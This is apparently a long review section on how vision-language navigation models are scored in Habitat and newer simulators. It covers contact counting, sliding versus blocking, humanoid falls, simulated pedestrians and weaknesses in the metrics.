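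Scores on the full set of episodes are more uncertain than the number of episodes suggests, because many episodes share the same rooms. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) is unusual in publishing an interval with its score. Its small model succeeded on 40.8% of the 3,669 English RxR-CE episodes, with an interval from 36.9% to 44.6%, more than twice as wide as it would be if the episodes were unrelated. The paper also found that 99 of the goals could not be reached in its version of the simulator, which limited the highest possible score there to about 97%.

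Another weakness is that developers have access to the validation episodes. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the organisers shut down the official test server, which kept the goals secret, and that they now recommend the unseen validation episodes for comparisons. A team can therefore try many versions of a model on the same episodes and publish the best. Robostral Navigate's 77.43%, for example, is the highest score it reached on these episodes during its reinforcement learning run. This suggests that the team chose which version to publish partly by that score, which would inflate the score a little. The NavGPT-3 team was more careful when developing the software around its models, and used 100 episodes from the training buildings.

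Independent reruns have reproduced benchmark scores fairly closely. *DeepInsight II* (2026) ran three models in a single setup on R2R-CE. The percentage scores differed from the reference figures by no more than 0.55 points for one model, 2.05 for another and 3.81 for the third. A gap of two or three points between systems from different laboratories therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the 40-point gap between NaVid and Robostral Navigate should.

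The claim that NavGPT-3 matches people on RxR-CE relies on a human figure from the original RxR, in which people moved between fixed viewpoints. NavGPT-3 had to steer through continuous space, which is arguably harder, so the comparison probably does not favor it. But the human figure reflects how well people understood the instructions, and nobody measured how well they would have driven a robot.

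### When the simulator does the driving

Some models, including Robostral Navigate, output waypoints, and Habitat's pathfinder moves the simulated robot from one to the next.

The pathfinder uses a navigation mesh, a map of all the floor on which the simulated robot fits, which Habitat computes from the scan's geometry. It finds the shortest route across the mesh to each waypoint it receives. Because the mesh leaves out the floor occupied by a table, the route goes around the table even if the model failed to detect it. In effect, the robot has a perfect map of every obstacle between itself and the waypoint.

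The score is still a fair test of whether the model understood the instruction, because a poor waypoint can send the robot into the wrong room. It doesn't measure obstacle avoidance, which Mistral's diffusion policy handles on a physical robot. The pathfinder may also account for some of the high SPL, since it never pauses or takes corners wide.

*X-Nav Technical Report* describes its system both in simulation and on a humanoid robot. In simulation, the MELIOR-N model marks a point in the image, the simulator's depth data turns that point into a position, and a planner finds a path on the navigation mesh. On the robot, a LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the point and separate software steers around obstacles. The benchmark score of 70.5% comes from the simulated version, which uses the simulator's perfect geometry in place of the components that would keep the humanoid from walking into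 someone.

The same team built MELIOR-A, which outputs forward steps and turns that the simulator executes one by one. It scored lower than MELIOR-N on R2R-CE, at 66.1%, but higher on RxR-CE, at 64.3% compared with 60.9%. The two models have different base networks, so the results do not show how many points the pathfinder adds. A useful experiment would run one waypoint model twice on the same episodes, once with the pathfinder and once with the physical robot's controller.

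A model that chooses every step itself has to get around furniture, but it can still score well after bumping into some. R2R-CE allows the robot to slide along whatever it touches, though RxR-CE does not.

### What a score of 77% means in a building

Robostral Navigate's score supports a fairly strong claim about its understanding of instructions. Given a new instruction in an unfamiliar scanned building, the model brought the robot to within 3 metres of the goal about three times in four. Its success rate was only two points higher (79.4%) in buildings from its training data, so it was not relying on memorised buildings.

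For many errands, though, the standard 3-metre threshold is too loose. A robot sent to the kitchen table could stop in the kitchen doorway and still be counted as successful. The X-Nav team measured how much the threshold matters over 100 episodes in a simulated copy of an office lobby. After extra training on recovering from mistakes and stopping, MELIOR-A ended within 3 metres of its goal in 80% of episodes, up from 40%. But it ended within 1 metre in only 20%, down from 28%, and within half a metre in 3%, so its ability to stop right in front of a target such as a vending machine had, if anything, declined.

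Benchmark routes are also short, typically 10 to 15 metres, and each has one goal. A hospital robot might have to collect a sample, take it to a laboratory and then return to its charger. The LHPR-VLN benchmark tests tasks like this, with two to four goals in a fixed order and a stricter requirement to stop within 1 metre of each. On 114 of its episodes, GPT-6 Astra reached 55% of the goals within the standard number of actions but completed only 21% of the full sequences.

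Every failure also counts the same in the success rate. A harmless early stop scores zero, as does a run that heads for the top of a staircase, and because the simulated robot cannot fall, nothing else in the results distinguishes the two. To use these runs as safety evidence, an assessor would need the recorded paths of both the successful episodes and the about 416 that failed.

The scans leave out most of what makes a building hazardous. They are static, so nobody moves a chair between runs. They contain no people, so no one can be injured, and a model that would stop for a child running out of a bedroom scores the same as one that would not. The tests also involve no hardware, so there are no worn brakes, smeared lenses or lost network connections.

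Habitat also pauses while the model chooses its next movement, so a slow response does not lower the score. In *NavGPT-3*, the version of GPT-6 Astra that scored 83% took an average of 6.2 seconds between movements. In that time, a robot moving along a real corridor at half a metre per second would travel about 3 metres, and a person walking towards it would cover more than twice as far.

There is also no standard factor for converting a simulator score into a real-world one. The success rate of the model that Wang and colleagues tested fell by nearly two thirds on a physical robot. By contrast, TAMP-Nav, which scores 66.2% on R2R-CE, completed 60 of 100 real trials in *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), which counted any safety intervention by the operator as a failure.

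## Simulator experiments that count contact with obstacles

The R2R-CE success rate doesn't count what the robot touches on the way, but Habitat detects contact at every step, so researchers can record it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) recorded contact for six published agents. For their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, which appeared in October 2026, they ran each agent with its weights unchanged on all 1,839 unseen R2R-CE episodes under two settings. With sliding, the usual setting for R2R-CE, a robot that drives into an obstacle glides along its edge, while with blocking it stays where it is until it turns away.

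When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle, depending on the agent. When obstacles blocked the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. A high score on R2R-CE is therefore poor evidence that a robot can get through a building without hitting obstacles.

### How Habitat detects contact

Habitat does not simulate solid bodies hitting each other. It moves a cylinder across the navigation mesh that its pathfinder also uses, and corrects any forward step that would end off the mesh. If the correction shortens the step, Habitat flags a contact:

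contact = 1 if ‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖², and 0 otherwise

Here p is the robot's starting position, p* is the position the agent commanded and p′ is the position Habitat allowed, all in metres. For a 25-centimetre step, a shortfall of 0.02 millimetres is enough to set the flag. Brushing a door frame and driving straight into a wall each count as one contact. Turning on the spot never counts, because a turning cylinder covers the same patch of floor.

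Pham and colleagues call an episode a dirty success if the robot reaches the goal but makes contact at least once. The dirty-success rate is

dirty-success rate = dirty successes / all successes

The rate leaves out failed episodes, so it should be read with the success rate. OmniNav, a VLA, succeeded in 67.5% of episodes with sliding, and 56.8% of those successes were dirty. Therefore, about 29% of all episodes (0.675 × (1 − 0.568)) were both successful and free of contact.

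Some navigation software does not use Habitat's flag and instead infers contact when the robot fails to move. This method can miss contacts when the robot slides along obstacles, because a robot that is already against a wall and drives into it at 45 degrees still moves about 18 centimetres. Pham and colleagues tested a version that counts a contact when a forward command moves the robot less than 0.1 millimetres. Depending on the agent and benchmark, it missed the contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which Habitat had flagged one. For the agent ETP-R1, it gave a dirty-success rate of 6.4% instead of 41.7%. A low collision count from this method may therefore only mean that the robot rarely got completely stuck.

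### Contact in successful runs

The six agents cover three kinds of design. OmniNav and StreamVLN are VLAs. ETPNav and its successor ETP-R1 build a graph of places as they go and choose which one to visit next. CMA and Seq2Seq are small recurrent networks from 2020 that serve as baselines. The table shows their R2R-CE results.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Share of successes that were dirty, sliding | Episodes successful and free of contact, sliding | Success, blocking |
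|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

The scores with sliding allowed are close to the published ones, which suggests the team set the agents up correctly. *OmniNav* (2025), for instance, reports a success rate of 69.5%, two points higher than in the rerun.

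OmniNav has the highest success rate but ranks fourth if only clean runs count. Among the other five agents, the dirty-success rate hardly varies, although ETP-R1 succeeds nearly three times as often as Seq2Seq. Agents have become better at following instructions but seem to have improved little or not at all at avoiding furniture, which makes sense if developers select models by success rate.

In a typical dirty success, the first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, depending on the agent, so the contacts were not just bumps against the target at the end of the run. ETP-R1's dirty successes had a mean of five contact steps and a median of three.

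Most contact happened in failed episodes. Successful episodes accounted for 1.2% to 42.1% of contact steps, depending on the agent, so a single collision rate for all episodes mainly describes failures. Publishing separate rates for successful and failed episodes would be more useful for safety, because a buyer who sees only successful demonstrations will miss the runs in which a robot pushes against a cupboard for minutes.

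Contact was more common on RxR-CE, which has longer routes and a wider robot. Pham and colleagues ran ETP-R1 and ETPNav on 1,223 of its episodes. With sliding, which the benchmark's official setting forbids, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3% of ETPNav's were dirty. With blocking, 65.1% of ETP-R1's successes were dirty, and its success rate fell from 64.4% to 24.9%.

### What blocking does to the scores

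When the simulator blocks a robot that clips a door frame instead of letting it slide past, the robot has to turn before it can move on, and many agents don't turn. With blocking, StreamVLN averaged 201.5 contact steps per episode, and 52.9% of its episodes reached the 500-action limit. This is probably because the camera image barely changes after each blocked attempt, so the network keeps outputting the same forward movement.

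A robot counted as stuck when at least five forward commands in a row produced no movement. The six agents got stuck in 4.2% to 6.3% of episodes with sliding and 43.4% to 70.5% with blocking. OmniNav had the highest share. It gives up after 25 decisions without progress, so it often ended an episode early instead of pushing until the limit. In a real home, stopping early would be the better way to fail.

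With blocking, the dirty-success rate fell for most agents, for example to 17.6% for StreamVLN. Between 44% and 91% of the runs that had been dirty successes became failures, which the rate excludes, so the drop doesn't mean that the agents drove more carefully. An agent can lower its dirty-success rate by failing whenever it touches something.

Between 11% and 42% of the clean successes also failed with blocking, even though a run without contact should unfold identically in both settings. Random differences between runs may partly explain this. Contact in the sliding run therefore can't account for every lost success, but dirty successes failed much more often than clean ones.

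The choice of setting can also reverse a ranking. OmniNav leads ETP-R1 by 2.9 points with sliding but trails it by 19.1 with blocking. Only three of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed stated which setting they used. This omission matters less on R2R-CE, where sliding is the norm, than on RxR-CE, which forbids sliding but where readers often cannot tell whether a team complied.

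### An independent measurement

A different group published similar measurements in the same month, in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly presents VeSTA, a method for training agents to avoid contact, but it also reports how existing agents perform on R2R-CE with blocking. The published scores in the table come from a comparison in *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced DualVLN. The last column is the number of contacts per 100 steps, averaged over episodes.

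| Agent | Published success | Success in the rerun, sliding | Success in the rerun, blocking | Contacts per 100 steps, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualVLN | 64.3% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 13.2 |
| Uni-NaVid | 47.0% | not run | 32.3% | 22.5 |
| StreamVLN | 56.9% | 57.1% | 30.3% | 39.0 |
| NaVILA | 54.0% | not run | 28.6% | 35.2 |
| NaVid | 37.4% | not run | 25.5% | 18.2 |
| JanusVLN | not listed | 58.0% | 24.8% | 54.5 |

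StreamVLN is the only agent tested in both studies, with similar results. Its success rate with blocking was 30.3% in this study and 27.7% in VLN-SAFE, and contact occurred on 39% and 41% of its steps, respectively. Two teams using separate software found that StreamVLN loses about half of its successes when it cannot slide, so a mistake in either team's software is unlikely to explain the loss.

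Contact varied widely between runs, which the averages do not show. With blocking, DualVLN touched nothing in 66.6% of its episodes, but in 13.4% more than half of its steps involved contact. Most of its contact therefore came from a minority of runs in which the robot got stuck, a problem that is easier to fix than frequent grazing on every route would be.

Agents that use a separate component for local movement kept more of their success rate on R2R-CE. Across the two studies, DualVLN, ETP-R1 and ETPNav lost 21% to 27% of their sliding success rate, while StreamVLN, JanusVLN, OmniNav, CMA and Seq2Seq lost 47% to 60%. In DualVLN, a large model marks a point in the image, and a small network uses new camera frames to update the path to it up to 30 times a second. ETPNav takes its candidate waypoints from depth images, and 84% of those waypoints lie in open space. Either design could plausibly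 help a robot avoid obstacles.

The explanation remains tentative because the agents also differ in their training data and sensors. OmniNav is also harder to compare because it normally jumps straight to its waypoints in the simulator, whereas Pham and colleagues made it travel there in ordinary steps. This change reduced its performance only slightly when sliding was allowed, but may have exposed it to more blocked movements. The advantage also disappeared on RxR-CE, where ETP-R1 and ETPNav each lost about 60% of their success rate. A component that steers a 10-centimetre robot through a doorway may fail with an 18-centimetre one, and robots that carry meals or linen are even wider.

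### Whether blocking is more realistic

The best evidence for blocking comes from an older experiment with a physical robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and ran nine navigation models in both the real room and its simulated copy. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, had to reach given coordinates. When the simulated robot could slide along obstacles it hit, nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

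The team found that models had learned to exploit sliding by pushing into walls and slipping around corners. Habitat measured each such movement as a straight line, even when the line passed through the wall, so some paths appeared shorter than the shortest possible route. On the physical robot, a bump sensor forced a stop at the first touch. Of the simulator settings the team tried, the combination that best predicted the real results had sliding turned off and no noise added to the robot's movements. It raised the correlation between simulated and real success to 0.844.

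The result comes from a small sample of nine models in one room, and none of the models followed spoken or written instructions. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which set out how to evaluate robots that search for objects, still turned sliding off because of this result. R2R-CE kept sliding, which is partly why its scores from different years remain comparable.

Testing a robot with blocking may exaggerate its weakness if it learned with sliding, though. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph. One agent with a pretrained vision network succeeded in 90.5% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding, and in 81.7% when trained and tested with blocking. When trained with sliding but tested with blocking, it succeeded in only 59.5%. Most of the drop from 90.5% therefore came from changing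 the rules between training and testing, and further training with blocking brought the agent back up to 79.6%.

The VLN-SAFE agents had no such chance to adapt, so their blocking scores are probably lower than the same designs could achieve. However, training with blocking does not always help. Monaci and colleagues also trained a smaller agent from scratch with blocking, and it reached only 31.7% in the blocking test, while the same design reached 54.6% after training with sliding. They suggest that the agent trained with blocking got stuck so often that it seldom saw the goal and learned little about recognising it.

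Physical robots can also back away from an obstacle, and a simple recovery routine can greatly raise the success rate. The ETPNav agent includes one called Tryout. If a forward step leaves the robot in the same place, Tryout turns it to seven headings in turn, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and tries a single step at each until the robot moves. The robot then returns to its original heading and continues. *ETPNav* (2023) reports a success rate on RxR-CE of 22.6% without Tryout and 54.8% with it. The paper's upper bound, in which the simulator carried the robot directly to each chosen place, was 55.0%.

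Pham and colleagues switched Tryout off so that all six agents faced the same conditions, and ETPNav scored 23.4% on their RxR-CE episodes. This is a fair way to compare networks, but the score greatly understates what the complete ETPNav system can do. The drops in success with blocking are best read as the effect of contact on a robot with no recovery behaviour.

Tryout starts only after the robot has hit something, so a run in which the robot recovers still includes contact. In ETPNav's tests with a planner that always chose the correct next place, Tryout reduced the average number of contacts on RxR-CE from 70 to 17 per episode and raised success from 36% to 89%. Seventeen contacts per episode might be acceptable for a light robot among cardboard boxes, but hardly for a heavy one in a hospital ward.

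### From contact to harm

A contact flag does not record force, speed or damage. Touching a curtain and driving into a glass cabinet both count as one contact, and Habitat does not record which object the robot touched. Nobody can convert a dirty-success rate of 40% into an expected number of injuries or broken objects without knowing at least the robot's mass and speed, its shape at the point of contact, and what it hit.

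The count can be too high because some edges of the navigation mesh have no visible surface beside them, for example where the scan is faulty. The simulator may then record contact with something that was never in the building. The count can also be too low, because the mesh leaves out objects that the scanner missed and the simulated robot is a slim cylinder, without a protruding arm or tray that could hit something as it turns. ETPNav reports that success fell as the robot's radius increased, and attributes the drop to more frequent collisions.

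A run without a recorded collision is also not necessarily safe, because the flag ignores near misses. In these static, unpopulated scenes, a robot can pass a centimetre from a table at full speed without triggering the flag, but the same movement would have injured a child standing against that side of the table.

Neither study tested the agents with the highest R2R-CE scores in 2026. Counting Robostral Navigate's contacts in the published setup would reveal little, because Habitat's pathfinder steers the robot. A useful count would require Mistral to run its own diffusion policy in the simulator with blocking turned on.

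## Simulations that add robot bodies and moving people

The standard Habitat tests represent the robot as a cylinder that cannot trip and whose camera never shakes, and nobody walks in front of it. Researchers have since built some simulators that add the physics of a robot's body and others that add moving people. Models succeed much less often in both, and how far their success rates fall depends on the robot as well as the model.

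### Walking instead of gliding

*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) moved the R2R routes into NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which computes the forces on a robot's joints and feet. Its benchmark, VLN-PE, includes humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. The navigation model still outputs simple moves, such as a short step forward or a turn. On a legged robot, a separate walking controller has to turn each move into leg motion while keeping the robot balanced.

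The walking controllers could not climb stairs reliably, so the team removed every route with stairs, which left 1,347 of the 1,839 unseen episodes. Volunteers also helped fill holes in the scanned floors that could have caught a robot's foot. The fall rates therefore cover only level, repaired floors and exclude falls on stairs, which could be the most dangerous kind.

The robot counts as fallen if it tips more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or if its centre of mass drops too close to its feet. It counts as stuck if it moves less than 20 centimetres and turns less than 15 degrees over 50 steps. The table shows results for the Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall.

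| Model | Success | Episodes with a fall | Episodes in which it got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 15.0% | 13.9% | 3.8% |
| CMA | 16.0% | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| NaVid | 22.4% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| CMA, after more training in VLN-PE | 23.3% | 18.6% | 4.8% |

Seq2Seq, CMA and NaVid lost 10, 16 and 18 percentage points of success compared with Habitat, which is 40% to 50% of what they had before. (The paper's introduction gives a relative drop of 34%, which does not fit these figures.)

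More training in VLN-PE made CMA succeed more often, but it also fell in more episodes, mainly because it walked further (8.6 metres per episode instead of 6.6). It fell a little over twice per 100 metres both before and after the extra training. NaVid fell only about 1.2 times per 100 metres. Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute this to the general knowledge of a large model, which is possible, but they compared only one such model with a few small ones.

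To isolate the effect of walking, the team also trained CMA from scratch on images from a smoothly gliding robot. CMA succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the test robot also glided. When the robot had to walk, CMA succeeded in only 13.5% and fell in a quarter of episodes. After training on images recorded while the robot walked, it succeeded in 18.8% and fell in 18.6%. Getting used to a swaying camera and imprecise steps therefore recovered most of the lost success but prevented less than a third of the falls.

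The choice of robot mattered just as much. With its Habitat training alone, CMA succeeded in 16.0% of episodes on the humanoid, 11.0% on the wheeled robot and 4.7% on the four-legged one, whose camera is only about half a metre above the floor. When the team added training data from all three robots, the figures rose to 26.9%, 20.0% and 23.8%. Much of the four-legged robot's difficulty evidently came from an unfamiliar view of the room, which is relatively easy to fix. NavFoM and Robostral Navigate were trained on data with varied camera heights, which was probably the right choice.

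Lighting and rendering also affect the results. In dim light, NaVid's success rate on the humanoid fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, while CMA, which also has a depth camera, lost less than two percentage points. In a laboratory scene that the team rebuilt from photographs with a different rendering method, NaVid mostly turned on the spot and succeeded in only 5.8% of episodes. The team suspects the cause was rendering noise that a person would not notice. A low score in a new simulator can therefore be partly due to the simulator's images rather than the difficulty of moving a real body.

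### Four models on four humanoids

*HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) compared robot bodies more systematically. The team ran four published models, without further training, on four humanoids in the same 933 episodes. The routes have a median length of about 10 metres and cover 87 indoor scenes, each with at least 100 square metres of open floor. The team discarded any route that a simulated robot could not walk stably when following a planned path.

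An episode ends if the robot falls. The main test for a fall is whether the robot's base drops by at least half the robot's height, either quickly or for at least two seconds. Each table cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of episodes with a fall.

| Robot | Height | NaVILA | StreamVLN | DualVLN | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-A | 1.61 m | 31.7% / 2.7% | 31.8% / 2.7% | 32.7% / 3.6% | 50.4% / 2.8% |
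| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m | 28.2% / 7.9% | 26.8% / 9.5% | 35.1% / 5.5% | 44.6% / 7.4% |
| Internal-B | 1.17 m | 26.8% / 7.0% | 21.5% / 7.9% | 30.2% / 7.1% | 49.8% / 10.0% |
| Unitree H1 | 1.80 m | 22.0% / 71.0% | 14.4% / 64.5% | 17.7% / 27.1% | 29.4% / 30.8% |

JanusVLN had the highest average success rate, 43.6%. Every model did worst on the H1, where the average success rate was 20.8%. JanusVLN's success rate was 21 points higher on Internal-A than on the H1, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst models on any single robot except Internal-B.

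Models that succeeded more often did not always fall less. On the H1, NaVILA had a higher success rate than DualVLN but fell in 71% of episodes, while DualVLN fell in 27%. DualVLN outputs continuous velocities, whereas the other three models output discrete steps and turns. Pham, Dao and colleagues suggest that smoother commands may help, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because JanusVLN also uses discrete moves and fell less than half as often as NaVILA.

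NaVILA's success rate on the H1 also looks too high. If every fall counted as a failure, NaVILA must have succeeded in about three quarters of the runs in which the H1 stayed upright, compared with 31% on the G1. The H1 may have stayed upright mainly on short, easy routes, or some runs may have counted as successes even though the robot ended up on the floor, because it was within 3 metres of the goal.

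The H1's height alone does not explain its falls. In VLN-PE's main comparison on the R2R routes, the H1 fell in 9% to 23% of unseen episodes, depending on the model, although VLN-PE counts falls more readily and can include even a moderate sideways lean. In VLN-PE's added set of synthetic homes, the range was 11% to 55%. The two benchmarks differ in their walking controllers, routes and most of their models. A fall rate therefore applies to a complete system, including the controller, and a team that updates the controller would have to measure the rate again.

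Even the lowest fall rates are high for a machine that works near people. Internal-A fell in about 2.8% of its episodes with JanusVLN, so at ten errands a day it would fall roughly every four days.

To check the simulator, the team ran DualVLN on a physical G1 in two rooms and in simulated copies of those rooms, for 20 pairs of runs. The final distance from the goal was similar in both, with a correlation of 0.935 and an average difference of 0.68 metres. This suggests that the simulator can predict where a robot will end up, but it doesn't test whether the fall rates are realistic.

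### Ducking, stepping over and turning sideways

A model that outputs waypoints or velocities treats the robot as a point on a floor plan. It can choose a route past a low lamp, but it cannot make a humanoid duck or tuck in its arms. In *TANGO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA that outputs target angles for 29 joints instead. A separate controller follows these targets and keeps the robot balanced.

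The training data came from a program that planned a path through a simulated home, generated a walking motion, and edited that motion so the robot would crouch, step over something or keep its arms clear. The program discarded any motion that made a simulated robot fall or collide, which left 64,633 trajectories.

For the test, the team placed low objects to step over, narrow gaps and overhead obstacles along the robot's routes. TANGO collided with something in 9.9% of episodes, compared with 15.8% to 19.0% for four systems built around InternVLA-N1, a planar model from the DualVLN group. The strongest of these also had LiDAR, while TANGO used only colour cameras. TANGO's success rate was slightly higher than that system's, at 43.8% against 41.9%. When the team left the edited motions out of the training data, TANGO's collision rate rose to 20.6%, so its advantage in avoiding collisions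 seems to come largely from examples of how to clear obstacles.

The team also tested planar models in the original scenes, without the added obstacles. A planar version of TANGO succeeded in 45.7% of episodes when the simulator moved the robot directly, but in 26.7% when the robot had to walk. InternVLA-N1's success rate barely fell, but its SPL dropped from 35.7% to 22.5% because it took much longer paths. Success in an idealised simulator is thus a poor guide to which planar model will perform best when the robot has to walk.

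TANGO's collision rate may well be higher outside the simulator. In simulation, about a tenth of trials included a collision. In 15 trials with a physical G1 in cluttered rooms, TANGO had about 11 collisions, even though the instructions specified when to duck, sidestep or step over something. If only a tenth of those trials had included a collision, they would have had to average about seven collisions each. The comparison is rough because the rooms were different.

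### Benchmarks with people

*Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) added animated people to the R2R buildings, but its robot still jumped between fixed viewpoints. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to continuous movement. *DyGeoVLN* (2026), a paper on a newer navigation model, describes HA-VLN as the dominant benchmark with moving people.

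HA-VLN 2.0 has 910 simulated people in 90 buildings. They talk on the phone, exercise or chat in groups. The robot crosses someone's path on 35.5% of its routes. The instructions mention these people, such as an instruction to avoid the couple chatting near the bar. They average 112 words, four times as long as those in R2R-CE.

The benchmark's two collision metrics are

total collision rate = (1/L) Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

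collision rate = (1/βL) Σᵢ min(cᵢ − aᵢ, 1)

where L is the number of episodes and cᵢ is the number of time steps in episode *i* with a collision within a metre of a person. The term aᵢ is the number of close encounters with people on the reference route, and β is the share of instructions that people affect. If the reference route passes close to two people and the robot has five collision steps, the episode adds three to the first sum and one to the second. With only two collision steps, it adds nothing to either. The formula therefore forgives one collision step for each expected encounter, which is a strange allowance for a safety metric.

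Under this formula, success also requires a collision count of zero. In unfamiliar buildings and without retraining, NaVid succeeded in 7% of episodes and had a collision rate of 67%, while NaVILA succeeded in 10% and had a collision rate of 61%. Training on the benchmark raised the success rate from 15% to 21% for BEVBert, an older agent that builds a map, but its collision rate barely changed, from 56% to 55%. ETPNav improved on both measures, though its collision rate was still 58%.

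People only partly explain these low success rates. When Dong and colleagues replaced the people with plain cylinders and removed the added interactions and movements, BEVBert's collision rate dropped from 56% to 35%, but its success rate rose only from 15% to 19%. The longer instructions and the ban on collisions probably explain much of the rest. The difference between NaVid's 7% here and its 37% on R2R-CE therefore can't all be attributed to people.

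The collision rate also depends heavily on how often the simulator checks for collisions, so readers need to know this interval to compare rates from different papers. With the usual 25-centimetre steps, the retrained BEVBert had a collision rate of 55%. When the robot took one-metre steps and the simulator checked only the end of each step, the rate fell to 26%, because the robot could in effect pass through a person mid-step. When the simulator checked the same one-metre steps every 25 centimetres, the rate rose to 94% and almost no episode succeeded.

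Wei and colleagues' Social-VLN similarly places moving pedestrians along R2R-CE routes so that the robot is likely to meet them. It adds a human collision rate, which measures failures caused by unsafe encounters with pedestrians. For training, the team generated 763,000 episodes in which a planner computed a new path whenever a person filled more than a set share of the camera image. These episodes give a model many examples of avoiding people it can see, but few of slowing down at a blind corner in case someone is around the corner.

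### When "social" means staying off the grass

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining a physical body with moving people. Its SocNav Bench places a four-legged Unitree Go2 in Isaac Sim copies of nine real places, including parks, streets and offices. In each of 180 tasks, the robot receives the coordinates of a goal 20 or 100 metres away. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal and collides fewer than three times, so a robot that hits two pedestrians can still succeed.

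By this standard, the SocialNav model succeeded in 86.1% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for CityWalker, the best of the older models. Much of that gap comes from training data. When the team trained SocialNav only on the real-robot recordings it also used for GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, SocialNav succeeded in 65.0% of tasks, while those three succeeded in between 41% and 46%.

The benchmark's main social metric is the distance compliance rate. For a successful run, it is

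distance compliance = distance travelled on permitted ground / total distance travelled

and for a failed run it is 0. Permitted ground includes pavements, crossings and indoor floors, while traffic lanes, cycle lanes and ornamental lawns are off limits. SocialNav scored 82.5% and CityWalker 36.1%. Because failures count as 0, most of this difference reflects how often each model arrived. Dividing by the success rates shows that SocialNav spent about 96% of its successful journeys on permitted ground and CityWalker about 76%. This is still a real improvement, and keeping a robot out of traffic is important for safety. But the metric does not measure how the robot behaves towards people. A robot that squeezes past a pushchair on the pavement has perfect compliance, and one that steps onto the grass to make room for it loses points.

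The training reward has the same gap, because its social term depends on the robot's distance from forbidden ground on a fixed map with no pedestrians.

### Distance and yielding

The continuous version of HA-VLN records a collision only when the robot's outline overlaps a person's, so like Habitat's contact flag, it doesn't count near misses. The version with fixed viewpoints uses a threshold of 3 metres, which would count almost any encounter in a narrow corridor. A measure of personal distance could record the shortest gap between the robot and any person, or how long the robot spent within, say, half a metre of someone. A useful measure would also account for speed, because if a robot moving at half a metre per second and a person walking at one metre per second head towards each other, a one-metre gap closes in two thirds of a second.

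Yielding means slowing, stopping or moving aside so that a person can continue. Dong and colleagues describe a physical robot that often paused for pedestrians, but neither HA-VLN nor SocNav Bench scores yielding. An evaluator could measure how often a simulated person had to change course, but only if the simulation allows people to change course.

### Pedestrians who follow a script

In HA-VLN, each person replays a motion of up to 120 frames that a generative model produced from a text description. Among those who move around, about 60% cover a metre or less and only 3.7% go further than two metres, so a robot in this benchmark meets few people who walk the length of a corridor towards it.

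SocNav Bench simulates moving pedestrians, each of whom takes the shortest path to a random destination at an average of one metre per second. There are at most six pedestrians per 100 metres of path. They do not cooperate with the robot, so the robot alone must avoid collisions.

Scripted pedestrians can make a robot look less safe than it is, because most adults would step around a slow robot and prevent many of the simulated collisions. They can also make it look safer than it is, because the scripts leave out people who stop to film the robot or change direction when it startles them, and children who run up to touch it. These errors need not cancel out, so no simple correction can convert a simulated collision rate into a rate for a real street.

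Pedestrians who never respond to the robot also limit training, because a model cannot learn from them that edging forward may make someone step back, or that stopping abruptly may make the person behind walk into the robot.

Tests with volunteers at least support the finding that people make navigation much harder. Dong and colleagues ran their best agent on a physical Go2 in offices, living rooms, hallways and lobbies. It succeeded in 44% of runs in empty rooms and 18% of runs with two to four volunteers moving freely. Some collisions happened when a volunteer suddenly stood up or changed direction. The short, repeating motions in the simulator do little to prepare a robot for such movements.

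None of these simulators combines people with a humanoid that can fall. VLN-PE and HumanoidVLN count falls, but in empty buildings. HA-VLN includes people, but its simulated robot cannot lose its balance. SocNav Bench uses a four-legged robot and reports no fall rate. No one has yet measured how often a humanoid would fall onto someone, or fall because it swerved to avoid them.

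## Stress tests with damaged sensors and unfamiliar commands

Most simulator tests, even those with walking robots and moving people, give the model clean camera images, accurate depth readings and instructions in a familiar style. In a real home, the lens may be smeared, the depth camera may misread a glass door, and a visitor may phrase a request in an unusual way. To measure the effect of one such change, researchers run a model on a set of episodes, repeat them with one input altered, and compare the success rates. Because the buildings, routes and goals stay the same, any drop in success rate beyond random variation must come from the altered input.

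Two benchmarks from 2026 use this design on a large scale. NavTrust damages the inputs of seven published systems. The other, from Nokia Bell Labs, changes the commands, surroundings and sensors of general models that its team retrained to drive. In both, some models that relied on range sensors failed badly when the range data was wrong or missing.

### Damaged camera images

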